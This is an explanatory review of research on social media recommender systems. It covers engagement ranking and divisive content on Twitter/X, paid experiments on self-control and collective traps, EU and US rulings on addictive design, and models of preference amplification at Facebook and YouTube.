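A few dozen answers about a whole recommender reveal little, so Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people about individual tweets for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website for paid online tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, with the two feeds mixed together.

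This design helps separate two explanations for an angry feed. People may follow angry accounts, in which case a chronological feed would be angry too, or the ranking may favour angry posts. A third possibility is that people prefer the angrier posts from the accounts they follow and have no way to ask for them. To check this, the survey asked for each tweet whether they wanted to be shown others like it.

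The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds, in standard deviations of the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The questions about hostility and political opponents applied only to political tweets.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
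| Hostility towards a political out-group | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranking favoured emotional and partisan tweets, as Milli and colleagues had predicted. Readers also felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. The researchers had expected them to be happier but less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring people back.

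The last row of the table matters most for exploitation, and its results are mixed. Readers slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, so the audit does not show that Twitter's ranking filled people's feeds with things they didn't want. For political tweets, however, readers preferred the chronological selection by a small margin. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. One would expect both the preference about political tweets and the extra time if the ranking exploits reactions that people don't endorse, but this is not proof, because the audit did not track which of these tweets the participants would have lingered on or answered.

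The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered only one point in time. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

### A feed made from people's answers

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to build a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty they had collected. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's.

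But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer Republican insults about Democrats but about as many Democratic insults about Republicans. Participants felt much the same about both sides as they did with Twitter's ranking.

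Ranking by stated preferences may therefore replace a feed that provokes people with one that agrees with them. Milli and colleagues contrast this with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that people favour their own political side partly by deliberate preference, in which case asking them to reflect will not remove the bias.

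When several tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues tried choosing those without hostility instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. But the test used only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter's engagement ranking had already picked half of them. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil posts by opponents that people would be glad to read.

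### Values and replies on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values rather than about posts. In September and October 2024, the users filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism, and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. An AI model labelled the values that each post expressed, and the researchers then estimated which values made a post by a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

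For each participant, the researchers compared the order of importance of the 19 values with the order in which other sources favoured them. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and −1 the reverse. Posts from followed accounts had a moderate positive correlation with participants' values (0.30), while the posts that the ranking favoured had a slight negative one (−0.15). The table shows these results by party, along with what participants did over the following 24 hours.

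| Match with the participant's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts favoured by the ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A second study by the same team found a similar mismatch for Democrats (−0.20) but a slight match for Republicans (0.04), so only the result for Democrats seems reliable. Participants in both parties believed the ranking mildly matched their values, which suggests most had not noticed the mismatch.

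Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts to argue. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with posts they object to may therefore be shown more such posts.

*How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), Stanford's own article about the research, overstates this by saying that people engage more readily with posts they object to than with posts they like. The table shows the opposite for likes and reposts, and replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, or about 65 of 961 actions by 149 people. That is a very small sample for estimating how two parties argue. People can also reply only to posts they see, so a feed containing posts they object to would produce some critical replies even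 if X gave replies no weight.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who had worked on the feed, gave better evidence for the explanation when he responded to the study. His post, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing rage bait, and that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. X had since multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, which Bier said had cut rage bait by an order of magnitude. If so, the 2024 data come from a formula that X has replaced, but Bier's account supports the researchers' view of how the old one worked.

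A mismatch of values is less clearly a harm. The ranking favoured posts about tradition, following rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. Someone who cares about other people may still want to read about a war or a burglary nearby, and a feed full of such news would count as misaligned. Milli and colleagues asked people directly what they wanted to see and found a slight overall preference for the ranked feed. The two studies used different versions of the algorithm and also measured different things. The contrast between them supports Lerman's argument that researchers should distinguish what people do from what they prefer and value.

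### Putting up with unwanted recommendations

People also spend time on things that neither anger nor interest them. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use *tolerance* to mean starting on an item out of curiosity, realising that it isn't what you want and carrying on anyway. They ran two surveys through a Chinese community for software developers and received 5,556 valid responses to one and 2,879 to the other.

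In the first survey, 94 per cent said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59 per cent said they felt frustrated or annoyed, or felt they had wasted their time, after spending a while on something that turned out not to interest them. Seventy per cent said they would eventually stop using a platform where this kept happening. These were yes-or-no questions, and "yes" was the natural answer to some of them. It is also easier to say you would leave a platform than to leave it.

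Zou and colleagues then looked for tolerance in records from Taobao, a shopping site, and Kuaishou, a short-video app. People who showed more of it in one week were more likely to be less active in the next. But on Taobao, they counted every click that didn't lead to a purchase or an item being added to a wishlist or basket as tolerance, which would include clicks by someone happily window-shopping. They also measured activity by clicks, so anyone who had an unusually busy week would score high on both tolerance and activity, and would probably click less the following week just by returning to normal.

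Their field test, which ran for seven days on a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users, is more convincing. Each experimental group had 80,000 users. The service's recommender had counted every click as a success. Zou and colleagues changed the training so that a click counted fully only if the user then watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. A click followed by less viewing counted as a failure in one version and as a weak success in another, with less weight the further the user fell below their average.

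In both versions, more users came back the next day, with gains of up to 0.67 per cent, while viewing time fell. This is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts if a feed becomes less moreish. Visits get shorter, but the reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, has more reason to return. Zou and colleagues also interpret the shorter sessions as time saved. But the new rule may have taught the system to recommend shorter videos, because people finish a larger share of short videos than of long ones. Nobody asked the users whether they were happier, and people also return to apps out of habit.

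*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they wished they wanted. People were more likely to choose the items that matched their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But they felt that their time had been less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

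This is the clearest sign in these studies that clicks and considered judgement can favour different recommenders. But people did enjoy what they clicked on, which complicates the idea that engagement is a mere trick. If welfare depends on considered preferences, the later judgement should count for more, but a feed designed only for that judgement would deprive people of some pleasure.

### Why asking people is not enough

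Economists traditionally trust what people choose more than what they say, partly because, as Milli and colleagues note, what people say may not predict what they do and may depend on what they think the researcher hopes to hear. People may not admit to enjoying political abuse, for example, because most know it isn't respectable. They are even more likely to flatter themselves on a questionnaire about values, since few people like to describe themselves as uncaring. Part of the gap between stated values and the posts on X may therefore exist because people describe themselves too favorably.

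The desire to look good can't explain everything in the Twitter audit, however. If participants had only wanted to look good, they should have rejected insults aimed at their opponents, but the feed built from their answers kept those insults at roughly the same level. They seem to have been fairly candid about wanting to see their own side win.

Platforms also collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, and the people who respond to a pop-up may differ from those who close it. Companies partly get around this by training models to predict how each user would answer, though these models also reproduce any flaws in the answers. Milli and colleagues report on a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many platforms already use such predictions in ranking and that surveys can help keep users.

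A subtler problem is that these surveys usually concern single items. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the clips at the end of a long visit are no worse than those at the start, but they are worth nothing to the woman because she has had enough. Asked in a survey the next morning whether she wanted more clips like the twelfth, she could truthfully say yes. A feed based on her answers could contain only clips she likes and still keep her up until one.

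Matching a feed to a user's stated values has its own risks. Epstein's team has built a browser extension that reorders feeds this way, but Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" were a "very scary and dark reality". A user might reasonably want to hear from people with other values, and a ranking of 19 values offers no obvious way to express that.

The studies therefore give stronger evidence about ranking than about welfare. They show that training a recommender on different data changes what people see and do, and that users sometimes prefer, or later approve of, a different selection. Whether people would be better off without the feed depends, as in Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, on what they would otherwise be doing. Studies of longer exposure have often measured other outcomes, such as the shift in political attitudes described in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study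 shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). To measure the value of what people would do instead, researchers have to get them to do it, and some have paid users to stay off a platform for weeks.

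## Paying people to leave social media: experiments on self-control and shared use

Economists measure what a free service is worth to someone by finding the smallest payment they would accept to give it up. Someone who would leave Facebook for a month for $100, but not for $99, values that month at $100. The total across all users is the *consumer surplus*, the benefit they get beyond what they pay.

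Researchers often set the payment at random to keep people from naming an inflated price. If the random offer is at least as high as the price a participant names for leaving Facebook, she leaves and receives the full offer. Otherwise she keeps her account and gets nothing. Inflating her price to $150 would never increase her payment, but it could make her miss a $120 offer she would have accepted.

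A lapse of self-control can distort these prices. Suppose the man who means to sleep at eleven spends two hours on a video app every evening. In the morning, he judges the first hour to be worth $2 more to him than his next-best use of the time, and the second $0.50 less. In the evening, temptation adds $1 to what each hour seems worth, so he stays for both.

| When he names his price | Payment he requires to skip the evening | What he would pay for a lock after the first hour |
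|---|---|---|
| In the evening | $3.50 | Nothing |
| In the morning, expecting to stay for two hours | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| In the morning, expecting to stop after one | $2.00 | Nothing |

On reflection, he values the app at $1.50, but he names that price only if he answers in advance and knows his self-control is weak. Even then, only his willingness to pay for the lock shows that he watches too much. The price he puts on the app doesn't show this, because the app still does him more good than harm.

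### A bonus and a time limit

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, used this idea in an experiment with almost 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020. They recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not reveal the study's subject. Participants installed an app that recorded every five seconds what was open on their phones. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

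A random quarter of participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these six apps over 20 days, up to $150. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent, so they valued much of that time at less than $2.50 an hour. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

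Separately, a random 60 per cent of participants could set daily time limits for each app, with any change taking effect the next day. When time ran out, the app closed. Some people could extend the limit at once, some had to wait for up to 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. Nobody received a reward for setting limits, but 89 per cent set limits that would have cut their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had such limits at the end. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, though about half that time went to other apps on the phone. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

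Only 5 per cent of the people who took the first survey already used an app to limit their phone use, which is puzzling if so many want one. Allcott and colleagues suggest that existing tools may be too easy to evade, or that people may not know about them. In their own surveys, they also guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, and they expect that merely offering the feature would have had less effect.

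### Telling habit from temptation

In this research, *habit* means that using an app today increases the desire to use it later, and *temptation* means using it more than one would have chosen in advance. Habit alone need not be a problem. Someone who follows a long-running series may lose interest after a paid break, but has no reason to want a lock on the television. The demand for limits is therefore evidence of temptation. The lasting effect of the bonus is evidence of habit, because people with only temptation would return to their old use as soon as the payments stopped.

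Allcott and colleagues combine the two in a model. A person's stock of past use, s, grows with current use, x, and fades over time:

s(next period) = ρ × (s + x)

Temptation adds γ dollars an hour to what use seems to be worth in the moment. The main estimates follow from the experiment in a few steps:

1. A bonus of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day. In the model, it would therefore take about $2.68 an hour to reduce use by a full hour.
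2. The limits reduced use by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. A charge of $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect, so γ is $1.09.
3. The 19-minute reduction after the bonus was about a third of the reduction during it. Each extra minute of use therefore adds about a third of a minute to use in the next period, and less after that.
4. In the long run, these additions roughly double the effect of temptation, from 24 to 48 minutes a day.

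Allcott and colleagues attribute those 48 minutes, or 31 per cent of use, to self-control problems. About half of that estimate comes directly from the experiment and the rest from their model. If habit worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people's motivation may have worn off. On the other hand, their main estimate may be too low, because it assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which is unlikely when some people could extend them immediately. Most of their alternative estimates are higher than 31 per cent.

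Participants without a bonus or limits underestimated their future use by only about 4 per cent, which is close to the perfect foresight that Kleinberg and colleagues attribute to the reflective self. Those with the bonus correctly predicted that its effects would last, so they seem to have understood that their use was habitual. Yet they hardly cut back in the three weeks before the bonus began, even though doing so would have made the later reduction easier.

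The estimates rest on the normative assumption that choices made in advance show what people really want. Someone who sets a strict limit on Sunday may have forgotten how bored they get on weekday evenings. But people kept their limits for weeks even though they could have relaxed them with a day's notice, so forgetfulness is unlikely to explain much of the demand for limits.

Overuse also varies widely. In their policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

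Each person's monetary loss is modest. The cost of overuse rises from almost nothing for the first minute, to which the person was nearly indifferent, to a rate of $1.09 an hour for the last. Averaged over 24 minutes, that comes to about $0.22 a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 people would give up for the limits. The 2026 brief multiplies this loss by 254 million American users to get $20.3 billion a year.

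### How people feel after leaving

The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could be chance. People mainly reported better concentration and less distraction, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. In an earlier experiment by Allcott and other colleagues, deactivating Facebook for four weeks also raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations.

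*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, run before the 2020 American election. One group left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and a control group left for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The gain from leaving Facebook seemed to come from people over 35, and the gain from leaving Instagram from women under 25, but these comparisons were exploratory.

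An improvement of 0.06 would move a typical person up about two places in a group of 100. Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being* puts the gains at 15 to 22 per cent of those from an average psychological intervention. It reports that the study had over 35,000 participants and Meta as a partner. Participants knew whether they had left, so their expectations may have influenced their answers, and the weeks before an election may be an unusually unpleasant time to be on Facebook. Such small average gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that these platforms make most adults miserable, though the averages could hide serious harm to a few.

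Mood also differs from welfare. A woman may feel calmer without Facebook and still want it back because that is where she hears about her cousins' children.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

When only one person leaves a platform, everyone they know is still there. Suppose a student lives on a corridor where everyone uses the same video app. The table shows how much better or worse off she is in each situation, in dollars a month, than if nobody on the corridor had the app.

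| | Nobody else uses the app | Everyone else uses the app |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | +30 | −20 |
| She does not | 0 | −70 |

When everyone uses the app, she is $20 worse off than if it did not exist, perhaps because people look at their phones all through dinner. If only she leaves, she also misses the jokes and invitations, and her loss grows to $70. She would therefore need to be paid $50 to leave on her own, but would pay $20 to have everyone leave, herself included.

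The student has made no mistake and doesn't lack self-control. A personal time limit would not help her, and an informal agreement to quit would probably collapse, because once the others had left she would gain $30 by going back. Economists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each student does better by using the app whatever the others do, but they all end up worse off than if nobody used it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern among American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. In the summer of 2023, they asked the students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under different conditions. The table shows the results for active users.

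| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment required to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment required to leave after the researchers had asked other participating students to do so for money | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for all participating students, including themselves, to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The pattern is clear for TikTok and weaker for Instagram, which the median user still wanted to exist. Students who did not use the platforms would have paid even more to have others leave, an average of $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed on a platform they would rather not have, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

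These students were not typical. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part in a study that might require them to leave the platforms, and they probably liked the platforms less than those who refused. Among Instagram users, 57 per cent of those who agreed said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Even among those who refused, a large share, 39 per cent, said the same.

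The mass departure also never happened. The researchers had promised to carry it out at any university where they could recruit two-thirds of the students, but they did not reach that share anywhere, and they concede that their instructions came close to deception. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of a mass departure at 45 per cent on average. Those who thought it more likely were no more eager to keep the platform, so disbelief does not seem to explain the result.

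Students might also have enjoyed the thought of getting other people off their phones. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with navigation apps and found that users wanted to keep them even when deciding for everyone.

Asked a simpler question, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, although 60 per cent would have paid for their fellow students to leave it. These answers need not match, because four weeks away during a summer break is a much smaller change than the end of TikTok. Still, the share of users who are trapped could plausibly be a third or well over half.

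Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out in their research summary, *Product market traps in social media*, that a company can increase demand for its product by making life worse for people who don't use it. Their earlier paper gives the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so that everyone can see who lacks an iPhone. This tactic may lower welfare without exploiting any irrationality, unless people overestimate how much they would miss by not using the product.

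### The value of access

Most users still require a good deal of money to leave. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 19,923 American users of four platforms and found average values ranging from $78 a month for X to $101 for Facebook. This implies a national consumer surplus of $53 billion to $215 billion a year for each platform. Allcott and colleagues' experiment estimated the loss from poor self-control at only about $7 a month for all six apps. If both figures are roughly right, people use social media too much but still gain from having it.

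But Aral and colleagues measured how much people would have to be paid to leave a platform while others stay. The student on the corridor would require $50 to leave on her own, even though the app makes her worse off. High required payments therefore cannot show that users gain from a platform's existence. The evidence for a trap comes from a few hundred students and may not apply to a 50-year-old on Facebook.

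The two problems can also reinforce each other. A person who posts more than they meant to gives their friends more reason to look, which can strengthen the friends' own habits. Allcott and colleagues left this out of their model.

### Which part of the app does the harm

None of these experiments isolates the ranking algorithm. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the feed, along with friends' posts, notifications and endless scrolling. In *Digital Addiction*, participants reduced their use of web browsers more than their use of any app except Facebook. Browsers can open sites with feeds, but also shops, newspapers and other sites that can tempt people without a recommender.

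Aral and colleagues estimate that people's direct connections account for 8 to 24 per cent of a platform's value. The rest could come from good recommendations, but also from strangers' posts, local groups or things for sale, so researchers cannot attribute it all to the algorithm.

In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues propose a way to separate addictive features from merely engaging ones. A feature is addictive if people choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A feature is engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time in future. Both kinds increase viewing time, as better clips and more moreish ones do in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. To apply the test to a ranking algorithm, researchers would have to offer people the same app with and without the algorithm, keeping their friends and notifications the same.

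### Addictive design in law

In February 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Commission objected that infinite scroll keeps rewarding users with new videos and can push them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

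In a second finding on 6 November, the Commission argued that TikTok's "For You" feed can lead users into "rabbit holes" by showing them more and more videos about sadness, isolation or body image once they have watched a few. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reported that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The findings are not final, and TikTok can contest the evidence. It faces a fine of up to 6 per cent of global annual revenue.

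Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that Article 34 of the Act requires platforms to assess diligently the risks their design creates, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. In the November case, the Commission alleges that TikTok failed to do both. It does not have to prove that the feed injured any particular person. The same duties apply to Meta. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in May 2024, partly over whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children.

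In the leading US case, a Los Angeles jury in March 2026 found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in the design of their platforms. It awarded $6 million in damages to a young woman who said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. To prove negligence, a plaintiff generally has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure contributed to the plaintiff's injury. The case was the first of thousands of pending suits over social media addiction to reach trial.

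The experiments on adults could hardly have decided such a case either way. One person can be severely harmed even if the average effect is small, and Allcott and colleagues stress that their data don't support direct conclusions about people under 18. The jury also did not have to separate harm caused by the ranking algorithm from harm caused by the rest of the design.

In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, disputing the jury's conclusion that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube filed its own appeal within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

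## How recommendations can strengthen a taste: Facebook's model and experiment

The European Commission alleges that TikTok's feed leads users into rabbit holes. If it does, the extra videos might only satisfy an interest the users already had, or they might also strengthen it, an effect called preference amplification. The experiments on leaving social media cannot show which happens, because they measured how much people used an app and not what they wanted to see there.

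*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model of how recommendations can strengthen a taste and reports an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. Three of the four researchers worked at Facebook. The recommender in the model learns from users' feedback, as ordinary recommenders do, and users' tastes shift slightly in response to what it recommends, although it is not designed to change their tastes.

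### How the model works

The model repeats five steps:

1. The system describes each item by a list of features, x, and each user by a matching list of weights, u. It multiplies each weight by its feature and adds up the results to get a score, s = u·x. If a user's weights are 0.6 for humour and −0.2 for length, a video with 1 for humour and 0.5 for length scores 0.5.
2. It converts the score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item, σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). A score of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a score of 0.5 gives 62 per cent. "Liking" can mean any positive response, such as a click.
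3. It picks an item at random, with probability proportional to exp(βs). This rule is called *softmax*, and a larger β favours high scores more strongly. Given two videos with scores of 0.5 and −0.5, the system shows the first 73 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 88 per cent if β is 2.
4. The user likes the item or doesn't.
5. The system moves u towards the item's features if the user likes it more often than predicted, and away from them if less often.

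The fourth step contains the crucial assumption. The user's actual chance of liking an item differs slightly from the prediction, always in the direction of the score:

P(like) = σ(s) + γ × α × r(s), where r(s) = K·s·exp(−s²)

Here r is the *drift function*, and K is about 2.33, which keeps r between −1 and 1. The user's sensitivity, γ, lies between 0 and 1. The factor α is 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, so that the total stays a valid probability. Drift is zero when the user has no opinion of an item to reinforce, strongest at a score of about 0.7, and close to zero by a score of 3, when the opinion is firm and hardly changes.

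The simplest case has one feature and one item, with x = 1. Suppose u starts at 0.5, the user's sensitivity is 0.5 and the system's learning rate, which sets the size of its updates, is 1. The system predicts a 62 per cent chance of a like. Drift adds 0.5 × 0.38 × 0.91 = 0.17, so the actual chance is 79 per cent. The prediction is too low, so the system raises u by the difference.

| Updates so far | u | Predicted chance of a like | Actual chance of a like |
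|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 2.32 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The system's prediction keeps rising toward the user's actual chance of liking the item, which is also rising slightly. The prediction rises by 29 percentage points and the actual chance by only 12, so most of the change in the prediction comes from correcting a first guess that was too low.

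### Why tastes never settle

If u is 0, every score is 0. The system then correctly predicts a 50 per cent chance of a like for every item, so u does not drift. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this is the model's only *fixed point*, a state in which nothing changes, provided that the items' features vary enough.

The fixed point is unstable. If u moves even slightly away from 0, the user likes items with positive scores more than predicted and items with negative scores less than predicted. The system then moves u towards the positive-scoring items and away from the negative-scoring ones, which strengthens the taste that u already describes. The new value is u + Σ c(u·x)x, where c is a positive number for each item. The squared length of u therefore grows by at least 2Σ c(u·x)², which is positive unless every score is 0.

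The proof doesn't establish how fast this happens, which Kalimeris and colleagues leave as an open question. In the one-item example, after 200 updates, each new one adds only about 0.001 to u, so a taste that never settles in theory could look quite settled in practice.

The paper also states that if the features are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, every item's score moves away from zero. The proof works only if the catalogue has exactly as many items as features, but real catalogues have far more items. With more items, the growth of a strong taste can shrink a weak one. For example, if thrillers and comedies have partly opposite features, a user who loves thrillers and slightly likes comedies may come to like comedies less.

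### What happened in the simulations

Kalimeris and colleagues simulated the process with 100,000 invented items, and with films from MovieLens and songs from Yahoo. For the films and songs, they estimated starting tastes from the ratings of the 50 most active users. The formula generated everything after that, so these runs show how drift would change realistic tastes but don't show that real people's tastes drift.

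Scores moved towards the extremes, until the system predicted that users would almost certainly like some items and almost never like others. Recommendations also narrowed to the items that best matched the user's starting taste. They narrowed faster with a larger β, and more sensitive users changed more. When the system learned from 30 individual responses at a time instead of from averages, tastes still became more extreme, but the narrowing was less clear and varied widely from run to run.

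In another simulation, 1 per cent of the items were "problematic" and users started with a liking for that kind of item. The system recommended problematic items more and more often, even when they made up only 0.1 per cent of the catalogue. Ordinary items with similar features served as a bridge, becoming more common at first and then giving way to the problematic ones. Removing most of the problematic items may therefore not protect the users who like them most.

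Slower learning by the system reduced the narrowing, and Kalimeris and colleagues suggest it as a remedy. But the formula makes this result almost inevitable, because it defines the user's taste as the system's current estimate plus drift. If the system stopped updating its estimate, the user's taste would stop changing too, even if the same video appeared a thousand times. In real life, that much repetition would presumably have some effect on the user.

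### Borderline videos on Facebook

The field experiment concerned videos that Facebook's software classified as likely to contain borderline nudity. The videos complied with the platform's rules, but Kalimeris and colleagues thought that repeated exposure might bother people. The researchers looked for users whose viewing over a week consisted, on average, of more than 25 per cent such videos. For 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the videos' scores by 0.1, which made the videos much less likely to appear. Another 37,000 served as a control group.

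Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively fewer borderline videos than the control group. Its overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2 per cent. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), Facebook's own summary of the research, reports a 2 per cent rise in engagement, without the "up to".

Kalimeris and colleagues conclude that echo chambers can give people a bad experience and that reducing them can help. The experiment shows that Facebook's recommender was not maximising interactions for these users. But it measured what people saw and how often they interacted, not their tastes, so nobody knows whether the users had become keener on borderline videos before the experiment or became less keen during it. They may instead have had a steady, mild interest that the system overestimated.

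The rise in interactions is also hard to reconcile with the model, in which amplification makes users more likely to respond well to what the system shows them and so should benefit the company. On Facebook, interactions rose when the system showed people less of what they had been getting. One possible reason is that people watch borderline videos but don't want to like or comment on them under their own names. If so, replacing those videos with almost anything respectable would produce more likes, whether or not people enjoyed the replacements more. Kalimeris and colleagues call their evidence on engagement preliminary.

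*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a change in the user from a change in the system's picture of the user, which are easy to confuse. In its simulation of 20 rounds of film recommendations, users added some of the suggested films to their profiles. The profiles moved steadily away from where they began, and women's profiles moved further than men's, towards those of the male majority. The paper stresses that only the system's representation of people's tastes had changed, not the tastes themselves.

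A better test of amplification would vary people's exposure at random for some weeks, then give everyone the same choices and compare what they picked. The Facebook experiment varied exposure at random but didn't give everyone the same choices afterward.

### The amplification paradox

A recommender that favours some kind of content may not make people watch more of it. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) starts from two findings about YouTube that seem to conflict. Automated accounts that blindly follow its recommendations receive increasingly extreme videos. But viewing records suggest that real people mostly reach extreme videos in other ways, such as links on other websites.

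To explain this, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulated 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from Far Left to Far Right. The two extreme topics had 75 items each and appealed strongly to only a few users. At each step, the recommender found the ten users whose histories were most like the current user's and offered 20 items that those ten users had chosen.

In the first simulation, users picked from those 20 at random, like the automated accounts. Those who started with one Far Right item saw the topic's share of their recommendations rise from about 13 per cent to 17 per cent in 20 steps. In the second, users were more likely to pick items they valued. Users who started in the centre rarely saw or chose extreme items. On average, users chose fewer extreme items than they would have from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

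The recommender offered niche items to anyone who would choose them. Most users had little interest in these items and skipped them, so the system learned to show those users fewer. This explanation doesn't depend on politics, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues expect the same pattern for harmless niche subjects, such as Japanese carpentry.

They describe the model as similar to an "existence proof" because it shows that a simple mechanism could reconcile the two findings, not that YouTube works this way. The comparison with no recommender is also artificial because it assumes that people can choose from everything in the catalogue, which nobody can do on YouTube. Someone with an unusual interest might never find a video about it without recommendations, so a recommender could lower consumption relative to this benchmark and still raise it in practice.

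The two models cover different users. Kalimeris and colleagues model users who already like problematic items and whose tastes can grow. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues assume that everyone's tastes are fixed, and they average over users, most of whom don't want extreme items. A platform could have little effect on most users and still harm a few, as Facebook's focus on heavily exposed users implies. An audit with automated accounts would be a poor way to find those few, because the accounts have no tastes that could grow.

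### Other feedback loops and possible remedies

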